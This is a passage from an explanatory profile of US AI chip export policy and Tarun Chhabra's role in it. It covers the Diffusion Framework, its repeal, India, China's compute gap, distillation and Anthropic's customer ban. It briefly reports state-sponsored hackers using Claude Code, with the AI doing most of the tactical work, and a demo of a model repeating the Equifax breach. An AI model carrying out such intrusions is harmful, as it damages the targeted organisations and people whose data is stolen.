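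Small orders didn't need a licence or count towards the national cap. One buyer could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year this way, which was enough for most universities and ordinary businesses but far too little for a company training frontier models.

Data centre operators could import many more chips if they met security conditions and became "validated end users", a status that gave them a standing authorisation. A company based in a first-tier country could get one approval that covered most of the world, but it could place no more than a quarter of its total AI computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company based in the second tier needed a separate approval for each country, which allowed it up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents there by the end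 of 2027. It had to promise not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. Chips imported under either approval didn't count towards the cap.

The last part of the rule controlled model weights. Sending a closed model's weights abroad required a licence if its training had used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that no existing model had reached, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Companies storing such weights in first- or second-tier countries also had to meet security standards. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt because a licence can't stop a published file from spreading. The threshold would rise as open models improved, so that BIS never controlled a closed model weaker than an open one.

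### A second-tier country plans a data centre

Suppose a second-tier country wants a data centre with 150,000 H100s by the end of 2027. If the operator has no trusted status, the national cap allows only 50,000, or 100,000 if the country has an agreement with Washington. Even the higher cap is too low for the project, and it leaves nothing for any other large project in the country. Small orders don't solve the problem either, because the developers would need 89 buyers, each importing its full allowance in a single year, and BIS would probably treat the arrangement as evasion.

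A local company with trusted status could build the whole project, since 150,000 chips is well below its limit of 320,000. The local government would have to accept American security conditions on a site it might regard as a national asset.

The country could also invite an American cloud company. Because of the 7% limit, that company would need the equivalent of more than 2.1 million H100s worldwide, with at least half of them in the United States. Only the largest operators could expect to own that many by 2027. The rule therefore allowed large data centres in second-tier countries, but on terms that favoured American cloud companies and kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries.

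### The argument over the rule

After leaving government, Buchanan defended this approach by arguing that if computing power is fundamental to AI, and the United States and its allies dominate its supply, they should be careful where they send it (The National, 2025). The rule also encouraged foreign companies to adopt American security standards by letting those that did import more chips. Its supporters included the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who endorsed the approach before Chhabra joined the company.

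Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against it. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that countries facing American limits would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Chhabra had accepted the principle behind this objection in 2022, when he said a control makes no sense if another country's firms will take over the sales.

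Biden officials replied that China had no chips to spare. Huawei didn't appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones for use at home. This was a good answer for early 2025, but the American advantage would shrink if Chinese factories began making advanced chips in large numbers.

Allied governments objected instead to their ranking. The rule put almost two dozen NATO members in the second tier. It also split the European Union, which is meant to be a single market, by placing 17 of its 27 countries in that tier, and the European Commission publicly objected on the day of publication. The Carnegie Endowment's commentary, which was broadly sympathetic to the rule, pointed out that most countries would notice little because few planned data centres large enough to reach the caps, though their governments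 could still resent the low ranking. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned of a slow drift away from American technology rather than open defiance. It also argued that exempting open models would encourage developers in these countries to publish their models' weights, at a time when China was already presenting itself as a leader in open models.

Chhabra's Aspen Security Forum biography gives him general credit for export control policy, but his role in the Framework is otherwise undocumented, so it is unclear whether he favoured the caps or chose each country's tier. The Carnegie Endowment describes a long and sometimes contentious process among the departments that involved many compromises, so the final text may not match what any one official wanted.

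### Repeal and replacement

In May 2025, days before exporters would have had to comply with the Framework's main requirements, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Framework and told its staff not to enforce it. The department also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

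Formal repeal took another year and a half. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS submitted a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Framework was still in the federal rulebook. The GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the announcement not to enforce the Framework was a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

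In November 2026, BIS issued a replacement rule that formally repealed the Framework, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the new requirements, which took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule restores the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters.

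This is much narrower than Biden's worldwide system, with no tiers or national caps. It still addresses Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, the problem that led his officials to write the Framework, and it still favours American operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules itself, but in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC.

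### India as partner and second-tier country

Chhabra (2026), in *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on February 17, 2026, that he had helped devise and start the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technologies (iCET), a partnership with India, in 2022 and 2023. Through iCET the two governments agreed to cooperate on chips, AI, defence, nuclear energy, space and other technologies. The national security advisers of both countries ran it, because Chhabra thought ordinary departments would default to caution and delay. He had drawn the same lesson about relying on leaders' offices from the talks with allies over chipmaking equipment.

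Chhabra called India the most important "swing state" in the technology competition with China's Communist Party. India has its own reasons to reduce its dependence on China, including an unresolved border dispute and Chinese restrictions on the minerals and equipment its factories need. Chhabra noted that India had one chip factory under construction against more than 40 in China, and he did not expect it to compete soon in developing frontier models. He thought India's advantage lay in using AI on a huge scale, in fields such as medicine and farming, and that the methods it adopted could become standard across the developing world.

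Chhabra also proposed that the United States and India apply matching restrictions to Chinese telecommunications equipment, connected vehicles and similar products. That would create a market of nearly 1.8 billion people for suppliers that both governments trust. To receive advanced American technology, including AI chips, India would need credible export controls and monitoring to keep it from reaching China. He called this a "prerequisite for deeper technology sharing".

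That condition is the best defence of India's place in the second tier. The Framework also gave more chips to those who accepted more safeguards, and India is not a treaty ally. Trusted Indian companies and American cloud operators could both have built there without using up the national cap.

Still, the second-tier ranking fitted badly with the promises made under iCET. Indian officials had been negotiating a special relationship through the prime minister's office, but the Framework then gave India the same basic cap as states with much weaker ties to Washington. The cap came to one H100 for every 28,000 people in India, which has a population of 1.4 billion, while Norway, with fewer than six million people, had no cap. The ranking also gave a new argument to Indians who fear that Washington will strike a deal with Beijing and leave India out. Chhabra told the commission that Indian supporters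 of closer ties often meet opposition from people with this fear.

His written testimony doesn't mention the Framework, and there is no public record of whether he objected to India's placement while in government. He welcomed the Trump administration's February 2026 trade framework with India, which included a commitment to more trade in AI chips. India is not among the five countries BIS added to its licence requirements that November, so Washington would have to rely mainly on negotiation to secure the monitoring Chhabra wants.

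## His case for keeping the lead in computing power, 2025 to 2026

Since joining Anthropic, Chhabra has argued that limited access to advanced chips and the machines that make them is the main thing keeping China behind in AI, and that the United States and its allies should sell China neither. He made the case in his September 2025 interview with ChinaTalk and more fully in his written statement to a Senate subcommittee on December 2.

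### Three contests and one large gap

Chhabra says the United States and China are competing to build the most capable models, to get the rest of the world to adopt their technology, and to use AI in their own economies and armed forces. Building the best models takes energy, talent and compute, and he thinks China has plenty of energy and talent. He told senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. It also trains far more scientists and engineers. Its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, which would help it turn better AI into goods and weapons.

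Chips are the exception. China spent over $400 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024. It can't legally buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so its factories struggle to make advanced chips in quantity. Chhabra noted that Xi Jinping himself told the Politburo in April 2025 that China lacked "key core technologies".

Cheap electricity makes up for some of China's disadvantage in chips. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, his testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) described how Huawei links large numbers of weaker chips into one powerful system that uses more electricity than an American equivalent. But the method needs more chips, and China has trouble making enough of them.

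Computing power is less decisive in the contest for users abroad. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, pointed out that Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their top models, and that these models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chhabra wants to keep American chips out of China's data centres around the world, but anyone can download these models and run them just as well in an American data centre.

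### Why a temporary lead would matter

Chhabra doesn't expect the controls to hold China back permanently. He sees "next to no likelihood" of stopping indigenisation, China's effort to replace foreign technology with its own, and asks what the United States should do in the meantime. He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic expected AI to develop "transformative capabilities" within three years, or by about September 2028. Even if the odds were only 60% or 70%, he said, governments should prepare and not let the race become close.

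Most of his examples come from hacking. An Anthropic demonstration suggested that a model could repeat the Equifax breach, a huge theft of personal data from an American credit agency, for less than fifty cents. In November 2025 the company reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Chhabra called this "a harbinger, not an anomaly". The case is good evidence that AI is changing espionage but weaker evidence for chip controls, because the hackers used an American model.

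His case depends heavily on the three-year estimate. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, a lead that lasts until 2032 will have been worthwhile, even if the controls also pushed China to build a stronger chip industry. If it takes fifteen years, China may have its own advanced chips by then, and American companies will have lost a large market for little benefit.

### What he asked Congress to do

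Chhabra made four recommendations, including that Washington keep Blackwell chips, Nvidia's best at the time, out of China and block sales of the older but still powerful H200 there. If AI keeps improving at its current rate, he wrote, relaxing the controls will look like "strategic folly" comparable to letting China into the World Trade Organization.

He considered chipmaking equipment a more durable source of leverage than finished chips. China can stockpile or smuggle chips, but a full set of machines would give it years of production. He wanted allies to adopt controls as strict as the American ones, more bans to cover all of China rather than particular factories, and the supply of parts and servicing to end. He also wanted American chip factories to avoid Chinese tools.

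He next targeted remote access, both to rented chips abroad and to American models that Chinese companies use through foreign subsidiaries. Finally, he proposed voluntary standards for trusted AI, agreed with allies, under which developers would test models before release and publish the results.

The Trump administration has since acted on part of this. Its November 2026 rule on remote access requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule still controls the shipment of chips, not the renting of them. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would control renting directly, but the Senate has not passed it.

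There has been less progress on equipment. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that China was still buying enormous volumes of equipment from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and from American suppliers through loopholes.

### Checking the size of the gap

In his Senate statement, Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made about a hundred times as many of them. Multiplying the two gives roughly 400 times as much new computing power.

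Estimates for 2026 are much lower. Feith cited the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which expected American production to equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's to equal 62,000 to 160,000, which would make American output 43 to 111 times as large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, a ratio of more than 25 to 1 in Nvidia's favor. Both comparisons leave out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, which planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

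The mistake is probably in the number of chips. Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, a wider gap than Chhabra described. Dividing the Institute for Progress totals by five to eight suggests that American companies make very roughly 5 to 22 times as many chips, not a hundred times. A hundredfold lead is plausible for total computing power, but if that is what the figure measures, multiplying it by four counts the difference in chip quality twice.

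Chinese developers also use imported, smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts these along with domestic chips and estimates that China can use the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The leading chip designers had supplied the equivalent of about 20 million worldwide, so by this measure China can use about a seventh of the total.

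Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting only chips they own and excluding smuggled ones. Separately, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by then, most likely about 660,000. Renting supplies another quarter of China's compute, according to Institute for Progress research cited in ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

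Chhabra's figures therefore describe how far behind China would be if it had to rely on its own factories. They show what strict controls could achieve but greatly overstate the disadvantage Chinese developers face now.

Anthropic and Nvidia had already quarrelled about smuggling in April 2025, when Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales". Better evidence of large-scale smuggling came in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a major Nvidia customer, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers to China through Malaysia.

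### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, have argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers tied to American technology and denies Huawei the revenue it needs to catch up. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Developers are tied to Nvidia partly through CUDA, the software they use to program its chips, because rewriting a large system for another company's chips takes a lot of work.

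Chhabra argues that China buys a technology until it can make its own, then pushes out the foreign supplier and finally competes for that supplier's customers abroad. He also doubts that CUDA is much of an obstacle. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips, and he told ChinaTalk that if one company's engineers can do that, a determined state probably can too.

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, but it allowed them again in July. Trump approved H200 exports in December, after Chhabra had urged senators to resist them. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026, and the government imposed a 25% tariff on the chips. Amodei compared the policy to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

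Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Beijing let the first deliveries through in August but required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

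The US government eventually approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips, by ChinaTechNews' count. But in November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China would not allow large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter to October 25 and then stopped shipping them.

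Beijing's refusal of chips that its own companies wanted is Chhabra's best evidence on this point. Huang could answer that Beijing had learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may well be true, but offering the H200 did not restore Beijing's trust. The episode supports Chhabra's warning about the harm the sales would do less well, because China's import limits kept most of the chips out.

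### Have the controls strengthened China's chip industry?

Chan accepts that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but thinks they may speed up China's chip development in the longer term. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. Chinese AI developers now work closely with Huawei and Cambricon to make their software and chips work together, which they had much less reason to do when they could buy from Nvidia. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

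Greg Allen, a CSIS researcher who testified alongside Chhabra in December 2025, distinguished China's desire to make its own chips from its ability to make them. He agreed that American controls had increased the desire. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, the memory chipmaker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to replacing American suppliers because it had seen what happened to ZTE. But China also came to dominate solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States imposed no controls and in some cases helped Chinese suppliers grow. More than 95% of the parts in Tesla's Shanghai cars come from local suppliers, many of which now also supply its competitors.

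The solar and car examples show that China is ambitious even without export controls to push it. They are weaker evidence about chips, which are far harder to make, as Allen stressed. The forecasts for chips favour Chhabra for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Chan's warning concerns a later period, and Chhabra has conceded that China will eventually succeed. They disagree mainly about how much the next few years matter.

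### DeepSeek and the distillation dispute

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Chhabra, following Amodei, draws the opposite lesson, because China had brilliant engineers, power and capital but was still held back by a shortage of hardware. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said much the same in 2024: "Money has never been the problem for us". Allen cited Liang's estimate that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

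That is a handicap, but Chinese developers have stayed close. In April 2026 Chan put their top models "several months or more" behind. Export controls explain only some of the difference, because American developers would probably have far more compute even without them. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

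Smuggled and rented chips also helped China keep up. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. This supports Chhabra's view that good hardware is hard to do without. It also means that the controls, as the government has enforced them, have left the United States with a lead of months. That might be enough time to fix software flaws before Chinese models can find them, but it is a small margin for a lasting military advantage.

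Chhabra also attributes the narrow gap to distillation. He told the Senate that Chinese companies distil American models' outputs to "freeload" on American research and make up for their lack of compute. By April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all documented large distillation campaigns. Chan agreed that American companies should stop them, but said that distillation can improve a model only so far. He added that Chinese developers publish original research that American experts respect, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation and memory a model needs. If Chan is right, better defences against distillation would widen the American lead somewhat but not secure it.

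### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic already refused to offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies were buying access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or another restricted region. For example, a Singapore firm would lose access if a Chinese company owned 60% of it.

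Chhabra called the ban "very much a leadership decision", crediting Amodei. One of Chhabra's reasons for it was the same as for the chip controls, that Chinese companies can't refuse to help the army and security services. They could also build products on Claude that compete with American ones. Their heavy use also made distillation harder to detect, because distillation queries look much like those of any busy customer.

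An ownership rule does little against people who hide their identities, as the people behind the distillation campaigns did through networks of accounts set up for that purpose. Still, Anthropic went further than the government. The Commerce Department briefly adopted a similar rule in 2025 for companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist, but shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate, as Feith recounted.

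### The charge that Anthropic is helping itself

Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider applying such restrictions to all American developers of frontier models. That would also stop Anthropic's barred customers from moving to its American competitors. His proposed standards for trusted AI would help the company too, since he expected them to produce "a stronger preference for transparent American AI models" in allied markets.

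In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to win rules that suit it and burden smaller companies. Critics also pointed to the company's hiring of former Biden officials, including Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California transparency law that exempted small developers and had given up significant revenue by refusing Chinese-controlled customers. Chhabra told the Senate that the company had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest".

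The lost sales are real, but Anthropic could still gain in the long run if Chinese rivals have fewer chips. A better answer to the charge against Chhabra is that in 2020, before Anthropic existed, he co-wrote a proposal to control chipmaking equipment. Feith, who held the senior technology post on Trump's NSC staff, makes nearly the same case for strict controls, so the argument isn't unique to Biden's officials or to Anthropic.

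Anthropic came into conflict with the US government in 2026 despite supporting a hard line on China. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and former officials including Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, urged the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In June the government imposed export controls, which S&P Global (2026) described as temporary, on Anthropic's most powerful models. Trump soon said the company had "behaved very responsibly" and hinted at easing the restrictions, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*. Chhabra probably worked on both disputes as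 head of national security policy, but there is little public evidence of what he did.
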